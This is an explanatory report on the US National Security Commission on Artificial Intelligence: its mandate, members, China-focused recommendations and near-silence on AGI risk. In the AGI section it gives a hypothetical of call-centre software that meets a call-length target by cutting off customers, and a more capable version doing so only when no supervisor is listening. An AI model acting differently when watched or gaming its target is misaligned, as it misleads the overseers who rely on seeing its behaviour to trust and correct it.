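# The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2019–2021) and its near-silence on AGI risk

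## What was the commission, and what did Congress ask it to do?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the United States government on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2019 to 2021. Congress created it in August 2018. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the fifteen-member commission, which delivered a final report of about 750 pages in March 2021 and closed that October.

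The commissioners presented AI mainly as a competition that the United States had to win against China. They wrote very little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, or about the danger of people losing control of it. One possible explanation is that Congress never asked them to address these subjects. The wording of the law gives this explanation some support, though less than one might expect.

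### From bill to commission

In March 2018 Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on emerging threats, introduced a bill to create the commission, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). It proposed a panel of eleven, all chosen by the Secretary of Defense and the leaders of the two armed services committees. Nextgov's *How Much Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten National Security* (2018) described lawmakers and technologists who feared that the country was falling behind as China spent heavily on research. The Pentagon was planning to spend $1.7 billion over five years on a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to C4ISRNET's *How Congress wants DoD to tackle AI and machine learning in 2019* (2018).

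Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto followed in May with a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). It raised the membership to fifteen and spread the appointments over more committees. The Office of Senator Cortez Masto (2018) presented the commission as a way to stay ahead of China while "building guardrails" for the government's own use of AI.

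House and Senate negotiators then put a commission into section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets military policy. President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) objected that the section placed the commission in the executive branch but let members of Congress appoint twelve of the fifteen commissioners. He said the administration would therefore treat it as an independent entity outside that branch.

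The leaders of six committees filled the twelve congressional seats, with each chair and each senior member of the minority party choosing one commissioner. The trade publication Inside Defense reported who chose whom.

| Committee | Republican chair's choice | Senior Democrat's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland | Robert Work |
| House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt | Eric Horvitz |
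| Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny | Chris Darby |
| House Intelligence | Safra Catz | Steve Chien |
| Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths | Ken Ford |
| House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy | Mignon Clyburn |

The Defense Department chose William Mark and Andrew Moore, and the Commerce Department chose Gilman Louie. Senator Mark Warner first nominated a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but replaced him with Darby after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. Several of the fifteen commissioners worked for Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle.

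Fourteen different officials filled the fifteen seats, so no single official could balance the panel as a whole or ensure that it included a specialist in the safety of advanced AI. The House science committee had no seat to fill, although the House had referred Stefanik's bill to it. The full list of members came out on 18 January 2019. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) doubted that the commission had enough money and time.

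### The mandate

Section 1051 centrally instructs the commission to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial ...", along with machine learning and associated technologies, to meet the country's national security and defense needs. It then lists ten lettered matters, which the commission reprinted in May 2020 in a request for public comments, *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

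Six of the ten matters concern gaining and keeping a lead in AI: American competitiveness (A), ways to keep a technological advantage (B), international trends and foreign investment (C), research spending (D), recruitment of talent (E) and sharing of training data (H). Three more cover risk, ethics and oversight. Matter F is the risks of American and foreign advances in the "military employment" of AI, including the laws of war and "escalation dynamics", or how a crisis or small clash grows into a larger war. Matter G is the ethics of future security and defense applications. Matter I is "consideration of the evolution of artificial intelligence and appropriate mechanism for managing such technology", again in relation to security and defense. Matter J is anything else the commissioners thought relevant to the common defense.

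So Congress did ask about military risk, escalation and ethics, and these subjects were already in Stefanik's original bill. The clause on the evolution of AI is missing from that bill but appears in the Senate bill, in a wider form without the words that tie it to security and defense. It is the closest thing in the mandate to a question about where AI was heading and who would manage it when it got there.

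One could fairly argue that the mandate helps to excuse a silence on AGI. Its main verb is "advance", and none of the ten matters mentions general AI, safety, accidents or loss of control. Matter F covers the military use of AI, which would not include a company losing control of a general system in its own laboratory. This wording helps to explain why the commissioners leaned towards promoting AI.

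It does not show that AGI was out of bounds. Matter I covered the technology's future, and a system that nobody could control would plainly bear on the common defense, which is all that matter J required. The commissioners read their brief broadly on other subjects. They wrote a series of special papers on the COVID-19 pandemic. They also gave a chapter of the final report to intellectual property, which the Senate bill had listed but the enacted list does not name (though it fits well enough under competitiveness). In *Joint Written Testimony* to a House subcommittee, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) called their work "as expansive as the task at hand" and said that in this field "one quickly becomes entrepreneurial by necessity". Commissioners who read their brief this broadly could have taken up AGI if they had wanted to.

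While the commission was still at work, the Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, also urged it to balance the pursuit of military and technological advantage against the dangers of arms races, unintended escalation and "harmful accidents". The advice addressed matters on which the commission had asked for comments.

The lean towards promotion seems to have come partly from the commission's own early planning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a batch of the commission's internal papers, NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). One slide proposes five working groups: leadership in AI research, leadership in national security applications, AI for citizens and the economy, preparing citizens for an AI future, and international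 competitiveness. None corresponds to matter F or matter G. "Treaties" and "arms controls" are sub-headings under competitiveness, and the group on citizens has entries for "trust" and for how to "accelerate acceptance and excitement". These were only proposals, and some time between November 2019 and May 2020 the commission partly filled the gap by making ethics and responsible AI a separate line of effort. But when the commissioners restated their mandate in the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, they listed "the future evolution of AI" and left out the half of matter I about managing it.

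### What counted as AI

Section 1051 defines AI through five descriptions, which Congress took over from the two bills. In plain words, they are:

- a system that copes with varied and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from data;
- a system, in software or hardware, that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action;
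- a system designed to think or act like a human;
- a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals.

The definition doesn't limit how many tasks a system may perform. A spam filter qualifies because it learns from data, and a machine that could do any office job would probably meet all five criteria. The definition therefore covers AGI, and the commissioners could not have argued otherwise, but it gave them no reason to treat AGI separately. The internal papers include a page of alternative definitions, from the Defense Department and the OECD among others, and none of them distinguishes narrow from general AI either. Congress eventually wrote the distinction into a mandate. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the compromise defense bill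 for fiscal year 2026 would order the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, with AGI named in its remit.

Five terms matter for judging what the commission left out. *Narrow AI* is a system built or trained for one task or a few related tasks. Phones contain many such systems, and NSCAI's January 2021 draft pointed to photo tagging, voice assistants and face recognition. Face recognition can identify a phone's owner but cannot plan a holiday. *AGI* would be able to do many different jobs without being rebuilt for each one, like a capable new colleague who can draft a contract, learn the accounting software and sort out a delivery problem. Definitions of AGI vary, and many systems fall somewhere between the two terms.

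*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. For example, call-centre software set to keep calls short might learn to cut off customers with difficult problems, which would meet the firm's target but not be what the firm wanted. The stakes are higher in the armed forces, and Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) warns that misalignment could undermine "human command".

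An *accident* is unintended harm from a system that fails or behaves unexpectedly, as when a car's lane-keeping software follows an old road marking towards a barrier. The driver can still grab the wheel. In a *loss of control*, the software acts against the driver's wishes and the driver can't stop it with the wheel, the brake or the off switch. Accidents are common and need not involve loss of control. *Misuse* differs from both because the system does what its user wants. Schmidt and the other witnesses were describing misuse in their 2020 testimony when they worried that AI abroad might be "extremely reliable" and serve "terrible purposes".

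### The documents

The commission first met on 11 March 2019, in Washington, and heard briefings from the Defense and Commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and members of Congress. Its early slides show a final report due in October 2020, but Congress moved the deadline to March 2021 by amending section 1051 in the next year's defense act. Schmidt and colleagues told the House that AI was moving too fast for the commission to hold all its recommendations for the final report. By September 2020 it had made more than 80.

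| Date | Document or event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Initial report |
| November 2019 | Interim report: seven principles and 27 judgments |
| March 2020 | First quarterly recommendations |
| July 2020 | Second quarterly recommendations |
| October 2020 | Second interim report, with the third-quarter recommendations |
| January 2021 | Public draft of the final report |
| March 2021 | Final report |
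| 1 October 2021 | Dissolution |

The series keeps the tone of the opening letter in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), where the commissioners described themselves as determined to speed up American efforts "to win the AI competition". The October 2020 volume alone contained 66 proposed actions for Congress and the executive branch, according to ASME's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases 2020 Interim Report*. The commissioners approved the final report on 1 March 2021 at a public online meeting, scheduled for one hour in NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2021). They spent their remaining seven months urging the government to act on it. More than 19 of their recommendations had already gone into the defense act for fiscal year 2021, according to commission figures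 in ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*.

Much of this record is public partly because EPIC sued the commission in September 2019, after it refused to give EPIC records and information about upcoming meetings. A federal court ruled that December that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission, and in June 2020 that the commission also had to hold open meetings. By the time of its final report, the commission had held five public plenary sessions and posted more than 700 pages of draft material for comment.

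The final report has two parts of eight chapters each. Part 1, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, the armed forces, intelligence and government talent. It also includes the three chapters where a reader would first look for a discussion of danger: chapter 4 on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare, chapter 7 on "justified confidence" (the commission's term for trust in a system, based on evidence from testing and engineering practice), and chapter 8 on privacy and civil rights. Part 2, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers strategy towards China, talent, research funding, intellectual property, microchips, the protection of technology, alliances and related technologies.

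NSCAI's *The Final Report* follows its chapters with "blueprints for action", which break the recommendations down into steps for particular departments. The online contents list shows a blueprint for every chapter except chapter 4. The appendices include a technical glossary, draft legislation, a table of proposed funding and a shortened version of the commission's guidance on responsible development. A subject missing from the sixteen chapters may still appear in a blueprint, a draft bill or a glossary entry. The preface describes the report as a consensus of all fifteen members, so an argument that only one or two of them cared about could easily have been left out.

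## How did competition with China come to organise the report?

All fifteen commissioners could sign the same text about competition with China, and the subject came to organise nearly everything they wrote. They took it up in their first year, and their language about it hardened. In 2019 the chair and vice chair declined to say which country was ahead, but in March 2021 they wrote that the United States must win. Their case supported some very large recommendations, and it rested on a view of AI as a set of tools that countries use, in which general AI had no obvious place.

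### The theme in the documents

NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), one of the early papers that EPIC obtained, is a deck of more than a hundred slides. It dates from May 2019, two months after the commission's first meeting. Much of it is about consumer business, including WeChat, TikTok, ride-hailing, electric buses and mobile payments in India.

The deck has no named author, and parts of it probably originated inside Google. Some slides carry links that start with "go/", which Google uses for internal shortcuts. On one slide the author remarks that customers of an Indian payments company never "touch Google". On another the author warns that "we" might miss the talks that set norms for AI, while Apple, Amazon, Alibaba and Microsoft would be there, a worry that fits Google better than a federal commission. The deck is evidence of the material circulating at the commission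 early on, but it should not be treated as the view of the fifteen members.

It divided the life of a new technology into creation, adoption and iteration. The United States led in creation. Adoption went faster in China because the country had fewer old systems to replace, an enormous market and a government that pushed adoption. The main example was digital payments, which PayPal pioneered. Few Chinese shoppers had credit cards, so they went straight to paying by phone, and in 2018 payment apps in China handled $12.8 trillion against PayPal's $578 billion. With that many users, companies could keep improving the product until it was practically a new one, so a country that started behind in invention might end up ahead.

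Face recognition was the clearest case within AI. The breakthroughs came in the United States. Chinese police forces then became a large first customer for companies such as SenseTime, and the state had huge stores of face images for training the systems. The author called mass surveillance a "killer application" for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI.

Yet the deck is more cautious than the commission's later reports. Its author thought it "too soon to say" whether China's push would work, since most cutting-edge research on algorithms and chips still happened in the West and many centrally planned projects had failed. The author also corrected Western press accounts of China's "social credit" system, explaining that no national score decided people's lives and that the notorious blacklist was for people who had disobeyed court orders. On one slide, the author argues for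 cooperation between the two countries on AI, listing immediate problems (fairness, data privacy, and working out why a system gave a particular answer) and medium-term ones (cyber warfare, lost jobs, autonomous weapons). The slide has no long-term list, where one would expect to find general AI.

In the interim report of November 2019, NSCAI wrote that AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China". Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, were still careful about saying who was ahead. FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’* quoted Schmidt as saying that the report did not answer how far behind China was. Work said they had "tried not to have a scorecard" and wanted the United States to win "regardless of who the competitor is". According to Fortune (2019), the commissioners also wanted the two countries to set standards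 together for the responsible use of AI, and they acknowledged warnings from American academics and companies that visa and export controls would hurt the US economy.

The theme had grown by October 2020, when NSCAI's leaders opened the second interim report with a letter describing a technology competition that combined economic rivalry, great-power rivalry and a "fierce contest" between authoritarianism and democracy. In the final report five months later, Schmidt and Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China".

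The layout of the final report follows from that sentence. The opening chapter of Part 2, which the commission summarised online as *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, presents the seven chapters after it as parts of a plan to win, so the report treats immigration, patents, research grants and microchips as means to that end. Many of the threats in Part 1, from disinformation to drone swarms, also come from China and Russia.

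### The argument

Put in order, the commissioners' case has four premises:

1. AI adds to a country's power in every field, civilian and military.
2. Only the United States and China can lead in it.
3. China has a plan to lead and could overtake the United States within ten years.
4. American companies and universities cannot hold the lead without the government.

They concluded that the government must spend far more, reorganise itself around technology and adopt AI quickly.

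For the first premise, NSCAI argued in the final report's executive summary that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) adds a commercial mechanism. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and then its product, which attracts more users, until a few platforms dominate. The report covers shopping apps and social media because, if the dominant platforms were Chinese, Beijing could harvest foreign users' data and gain leverage over their governments.

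The second premise does not fit easily with another part of the draft's introduction. The commissioners wrote there that only two countries had the money, companies, talent and research base to lead, but also that AI tools were spreading fast and that people without expertise could use many of them. If the tools spread that easily, coming second matters less. The commissioners answered that cutting-edge work was getting more expensive even as older tools got cheaper, and Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs.

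The third premise rests on China's 2017 national AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030. In the draft, NSCAI wrote that Beijing backed "national champion" companies such as Huawei, Baidu and SenseTime, trained engineers in new AI hubs, built digital networks on several continents and acquired foreign know-how through investment, recruitment and espionage. Most of this shows effort and intent. NSCAI also made its forecast conditional, writing in the executive summary that China could take the lead in the next decade "if current trends do not change".

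The fourth premise has aged worst. In the draft's introduction, the commissioners claimed that even large technology companies "cannot be expected to compete with the resources of China". *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024. The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defense in fiscal year 2025. Companies found the money without waiting for the government. CSIS still thinks public research money matters, but that is a weaker claim than the commissioners made.

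None of the four premises mentions AGI, and the argument doesn't depend on it. The commissioners compared AI with electricity, and in the executive summary they wrote that the race was unlike the race to the Moon. There was no single machine to build first. In the draft they expected many of the most important effects to come from applying existing algorithms, "some more than a decade old". If that is how a country wins, its leaders should worry about old software, slow purchasing and a shortage of engineers, and AGI is a distant research topic.

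Near the end of the draft's introduction, NSCAI gave the advantage to whoever turns AI into applications first. The closing passage of the executive summary repeats much of the same text, but there NSCAI wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". This wording is closer to the argument for racing to AGI, in which an early lead in research compounds, but the commissioners did not develop the idea further in the summary.

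### What they asked for

The main recommendations correspond fairly directly to the conclusion. Most of the figures below come from the executive summary and the chair's letter. The Pentagon research budget figure comes from a news report by the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

| Aim | Main proposals | Figure or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Double non-defense federal spending on AI research every year; triple the number of National AI Research Institutes | $32 billion a year by 2026 |
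| Armed forces and intelligence | Become "AI-ready"; raise the Pentagon's AI research budget | 2025; $8 billion a year by 2025 |
| Microchips | Pay for factories in the United States; stay at least two generations ahead of China | About $35 billion |
| Export controls | Refuse China advanced chipmaking equipment, together with the Netherlands and Japan | Denial as the default |
| Talent | Found a Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve; fund fellowships; ease skilled immigration | Thousands of fellowships |
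| White House | Create a Technology Competitiveness Council under the Vice President | A national strategy every year |

Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for federal AI research a "modest down payment". They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow, and compared the effort to the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956 (about $96 billion in 2021 money). Part of the research budget would go through a new agency, the National Technology Foundation. The commissioners wanted it to take bigger risks than the National Science Foundation and to move ideas from the laboratory to the market, according to the blueprint for the research chapter, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021).

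Congress and two presidents did not come close to meeting the research funding target of $32 billion in 2026. Doubling funding every year to reach it would have required $4 billion in 2023 and $16 billion in 2025. CSIS reports $3.3 billion for 2025, which is about a fifth of that year's goal and less than the amount needed in 2023.

The executive summary lists what an "AI-ready" Defense Department was to have by 2025: shared data systems, a workforce comfortable with digital tools, faster purchasing and budgeting, new ideas about how to fight, and a network joining the services together. The department would also give up older weapons ill-suited to this kind of war. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners wanted the intelligence agencies to try to fully automate many tasks by 2030.

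Microchips were so prominent because American companies no longer made the most advanced ones at home. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, produced the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. The draft cites a Defense Department estimate that the United States would do only 8 percent of all chip manufacturing by 2022, down from 40 percent in the 1990s. The argument about chips is probably the strongest part of the case, because the dangers it describes (a blockade, an earthquake, a war over Taiwan) don't depend on who is ahead in AI.

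The export controls were the most openly competitive proposal. In the chapter summarised in NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, the commissioners wrote that controls should keep sensitive equipment from rivals and slow their efforts to build their own industries. The main targets were lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only a few companies make the advanced kind, so the commissioners wanted Washington to align its rules with those of the Dutch and Japanese governments. A Reuters story in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, quoted a commission official on China's promotion of authoritarianism abroad: "It boils down to semiconductors." The commissioners also noted that the Commerce Department had not identified any new technologies that needed control, more than two years after a 2018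 law told it to do so.

To coordinate all this, the commissioners drafted an executive order for the President to sign, which appears in the blueprint for chapter 9, NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021). The order would create the Technology Competitiveness Council and require it to produce a National Technology Strategy with nine elements, including an assessment of American leadership, an analysis of technology trends, research priorities, talent, partnerships abroad and the protection of technology. None of the nine addresses whether the technology itself might be dangerous. The omission matters because the commissioners wanted this council at the top of American technology policy and defined its duties themselves.

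### Was China a peer?

The commissioners' wording on this point varies, and the March letter is more alarming than chapter 9. In the January draft, they wrote that China was already a peer in "some areas" of research and applications. In the March letter, Schmidt and Work changed this to "many areas" and added that China led in some applications. In the summary of chapter 9, the commissioners gave China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States as the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade.

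The sourcing in the draft's introduction is thin for such an important claim. To support the statement that China was a peer, the commissioners cited *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an August 2020 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, the commission's own chair. The claim could still be right, and Schmidt may well know the field, but an independent source would have been easier to trust. For the forecast that China could pull ahead, the commissioners cited a December 2019 index from the news company Tortoise Media. In chapter 9 they conceded that the leading indexes generally put the United States first, with the gap closing.

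Other evidence in the commission's own papers points to an American lead in what is hardest to copy. The May 2019 deck includes a chart showing China's chip industry at about a ninth the size of America's, and its author noted that China spent more on importing chips than on importing oil. In the chapter on protecting technology, the commissioners cited talent researcher Remco Zwetsloot's finding that 85 to 90 percent of Chinese students who earned doctorates at American universities stayed in the country afterwards. The export controls also depended on such a lead, since refusing to sell China lithography machines only works if China can't make them.

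The draft cites China specialists mostly on what Beijing wanted and how it operated. Gregory Allen wrote *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) for CNAS, a Washington think tank, after four trips to China in the second half of 2018, during which he met officials, military researchers and company executives. The commissioners quoted him on the bargain behind the national champions, in which the state let companies such as SenseTime dominate their markets in return for extensive cooperation with the security services. They cited Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, on its interest in AI weapons. These sources are good evidence that Chinese leaders took AI seriously and tied it to security, but much weaker evidence of whether Chinese laboratories were as good as American ones.

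The record supports calling China a "peer in some areas" of AI, but the draft did not give enough evidence for the letter's claim that it was a "peer in many areas". China was strong in deploying certain kinds of AI, above all face recognition and payments, and it was publishing a good deal of respected research, but it depended on foreign suppliers for advanced chips.

Later official judgments have moved closer to the NSCAI commissioners' view. In November 2024, *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called the two countries "neck-and-neck", with the lead depending on the technology. It covers emerging technologies in general, including some where manufacturing matters a lot, so it can't settle whether the NSCAI's view of AI was correct in 2021. It does suggest that the NSCAI was right to doubt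 that the American lead would last without effort.

Little of the commission's evidence bears on whether China was racing for AGI. The deck describes a "national AI team" of four companies, to which the Chinese government had assigned self-driving cars, smart cities, medical imaging and voice recognition. These are all narrow AI, as are the draft's military examples, such as swarming drones. The 2017 plan's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 could include general systems, but it doesn't have to. The later evidence isn't decisive either. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed among China's motives self-sufficiency in technologies that foreigners could cut off and preparation for a possible conflict over Taiwan, but a government could want both without any interest in building AGI.

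Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* after leaving office that American policy had assumed for decades that Beijing was running "the same race" a few steps behind, and that the American lead would last. The commissioners had already rejected the second assumption, but they kept the first, writing throughout of one competition that one side would win. Sullivan also wrote that Washington needed a clear definition of success. The commissioners attached dates and dollar figures to the means of winning, but they did not define winning in either the letter or the executive summary.

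### The limits they set

Despite the talk of winning, NSCAI proposed only "targeted disentanglement" from China in the summary of chapter 9. The government would cut ties in a few key sectors and leave most joint research and trade alone. The commissioners called many of the links between the two countries' researchers mutually beneficial, and warned that cutting them abruptly would hurt Americans. They also ruled out copying China's methods, such as five-year plans and its fusion of civilian and military industry. They showed this restraint even though they put the cost of Chinese technology theft at $300 billion to $600 billion a year.

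The commissioners also wanted to keep talking to Beijing. The blueprint for chapter 9 proposes a regular high-level dialogue on science and technology, led by the State Department with the White House science office in a supporting role. The two countries would use it to find joint projects on problems such as climate change, public health and natural disasters, with reciprocal exchanges of staff and data. They would also use it to air complaints about data sharing, supply chains, technical standards and intellectual property. The commissioners proposed a separate dialogue on military risk so that quarrels over trade would not disrupt talks about avoiding war.

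By then, the role of AI in the proposed cooperation had changed. The 2019 deck proposes talks about problems with AI itself, such as fairness and understanding how systems reach their answers, and that year's interim report envisions the two countries writing standards for responsible AI together. In the 2021 blueprint, the shared problems are mostly ones that AI might help to solve. The blueprint lists standards among the current "challenges" with China, and the executive summary makes defending international technical standards a task for the US and its allies. The commissioners left AI safety off the civilian agenda, though they never said it was unsuitable for discussion with Beijing.

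The commissioners' concern about repression seems to have been sincere, and it had practical results. They wanted controls to keep high-end American AI chips out of systems that violate human rights. In the draft they condemned China's use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority. They also noted that over half of the world's advanced democracies used AI surveillance of some kind, and said these states needed limits too.

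But this concern also strengthened the race framing. Schmidt and Work called the contest a "values competition", and if the leading AI power will set the rules for everyone, losing to an authoritarian state threatens freedom as well as income. The commissioners had a vivid account of how AI could go badly, in which the wrong government acquired tools that worked as intended. The remedy for that danger is to develop the tools first, which does nothing about a system that nobody can control.

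## What did the commission say about artificial general intelligence?

The commissioners wrote only briefly about AGI. In the January 2021 draft of the final report, they gave it one paragraph of about 200 words, headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The paragraph is in "Artificial Intelligence in Context", a background chapter that explains the technology before the sixteen numbered chapters. The commissioners predicted that breakthroughs were decades away, expected enormous effects if they came, and advised the country to work towards them. They did not mention that a general system might be dangerous.

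On page 36 of its final report, the commission acknowledged the potential danger of AGI and called for research on value alignment. But it listed no blueprint for the chapter containing this passage among its "blueprints for action", and none of the sixteen chapter titles or summaries on the contents page mentions general AI.

### From "widely debated" to "decades away"

The commissioners had already discussed AGI once, in NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), which described it as the goal of building systems that can perform "all of the same intellectual tasks as humans". They listed what machines still did badly, including learning broadly, using common sense, applying the lessons of one task to another and coping with uncertainty. They wrote that the date of AGI's arrival was "widely debated", and for the near term they preferred to concentrate on handling "narrow" systems responsibly. They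 expected practice with those systems to help prepare the country for more autonomous machines later.

The decision to set AGI aside was defensible. The commissioners had about two years and a long list of subjects. They were open about the omission, gave a reason for it, and took no position on when AGI would arrive. They also knew that some people feared AI, and noted that "tech luminaries and blue ribbon panels" had warned of its dangers. Two pages after the paragraph on AGI, they described the possible outcomes of AI as ranging from beneficial to, potentially, "existentially threatening". They seem to have had misuse in mind, since the examples that follow are face recognition and deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio).

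The commission had earlier called the timing of AGI debated, but in its January 2021 draft it wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". It also stopped setting AGI aside, writing that the United States "should not shy away from studying, analyzing, and working to achieve" systems with more human-like capabilities.

The paragraph gives no reason for either change. The new certainty about timing is especially odd because OpenAI had published its language model GPT-3 in the meantime. That gave forecasters a reason to expect AGI sooner, or at least to be less sure that it would come late.

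### What the paragraph argues

The draft's paragraph has eight sentences. In the first two, the commissioners contrast existing AI, which has "narrow and deep competencies", with people, who learn without explicit instruction, transfer skills between tasks and draw on a large store of common sense.

They then define AGI as the goal of taking AI beyond "narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". This is a much lower bar than the interim report's. A system that can translate, write code and answer legal questions is well beyond one wedge of expertise, even if it can't do most office jobs.

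The definition also leaves out autonomy. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, includes a 1997 definition from work on international security. It describes AGI systems as usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The guide also notes that OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in terms of highly autonomous systems. Either definition would have suited a security commission better, because both directly raise the question of what happens when such a system takes over a person's work and nobody is directing it.

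The fourth sentence describes a debate about how AGI might arrive. Some researchers expected particular breakthroughs to produce it, and others expected the field to keep extending AI to one skill after another. The commissioners did not point out that a sudden breakthrough would give governments little warning, while gradual progress would give them many chances to notice and adjust. They also did not mention the debate over whether people could control AGI.

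The commission wrote that, whichever side was right, more general AI would require significant progress across the research areas in the chapter: teamwork between people and machines, new ways of learning, chips small enough to run AI on consumer devices, and reasoning. This list probably explains the forecast, since decades seems reasonable if AGI depends on several difficult research programmes succeeding.

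The commission's list of research frontiers did not include simply making neural networks larger and training them on more text, which was the approach behind GPT-3 and much of the progress that followed. To improve reasoning, the commissioners looked partly to "generalized structured ontologies", or organised catalogues of concepts and the relations between them. They also described hybrids that combine neural networks with the symbolic logic of earlier AI.

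In the seventh sentence, the commissioners wrote that more general AI "would have an enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security", but they didn't say whether the impact on security would be good or bad, or for whom. They then gave their forecast in the same sentence as the advice to keep working towards the goal.

The reasoning has a gap, because if AGI is distant enough to put off dealing with its dangers, it is hard to see why building it can't be put off too. And if the country should start now because long-term research takes decades, it should also start research now on keeping such systems under control.

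Useful safety rules were hard to write in 2021 because nobody knew how a general system would be designed. But the commissioners could have asked for measures that didn't depend on the design, such as an office to track progress or a regular estimate of how close the leading laboratories were to building one. The draft paragraph doesn't ask for any such measures, explain how a general system might escape control, or make safety a condition of pursuing one.

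The interim report's argument that good habits with narrow AI would carry over to general systems is a better defence. The commissioners developed those habits in some detail in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the practices behind the final report's chapters on justified confidence and civil liberties. Much of that advice would apply to a general system, but the paper was meant for government departments and agencies critical to national security. A company building AGI with no government customer would have had no reason to follow it.

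The draft chapter comes closest to discussing safety in a passage on reasoning, just before the AGI paragraph. The commissioners expected research on common sense to produce AI that could explain itself better and that made bias easier to detect. They called this "essential to improving trustworthiness of these more general AI technologies", so they expected AI to become more trustworthy as it became more capable.

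A system that knows more about the world will make fewer stupid mistakes, but it won't necessarily be better aligned. For example, call-centre software might cut off difficult customers because its makers told it to keep calls short. A more capable version might detect when a supervisor was listening and cut customers off only when no one was. Its owners would then have less reason to trust it, even though they would see fewer faults.

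### Two web articles and GPT-3

For such a consequential subject, the sourcing in the draft is very thin. The AGI paragraph has a single footnote, on the sentence about existing efforts to build more general AI. The commissioners cited two popular web articles there:

- Benedict Neo's *Top 4 AI companies leading in the race towards Artificial General Intelligence*, from the website Towards Data Science (April 2020);
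- Srishti Deoras's *9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI*, from Analytics India Magazine (July 2019).

The commissioners cited these articles only to show that companies were trying to build AGI, and the articles are adequate evidence of that. The commissioners gave no source for their forecast. Curiously, although they were so alert to races elsewhere, they cited an article about a "race towards" AGI and summarised the situation as "some efforts".

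The commission was able to find better sources for other topics in the same chapter. A table of current uses of AI has a row on monitoring livestock, and its footnote includes a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* paper on recognising wild animals.

The chapter's AGI forecast gives a date in decades without any range, but the chapter also contains a good argument against that forecast. Two pages before the AGI paragraph, the commissioners wrote that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult" and that five years earlier, few people would have predicted systems that could write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". They cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in a footnote. Yet in the draft's introduction, NSCAI had assured readers that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise" and that people could anticipate how research would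 turn into applications.

GPT-3 was also relevant because it showed some ability to learn without explicit instruction and carry skills between tasks, two of the abilities that the commissioners had listed as human. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, without preparing labelled examples for each task. A user could then type in a few examples of a new task (hence "few-shot" in the paper's title), and the model would often continue correctly with no further training. It did this unevenly and made many silly errors.

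In their table of AI applications, under "natural language understanding", the commissioners wrote that recent systems could answer questions, produce meaningful writing from a few clues and turn verbal descriptions into computer code, and they cited the GPT-3 paper again. For people, these would be three different jobs. By listing them as one application, the commissioners missed a sign that AI was already becoming more general.

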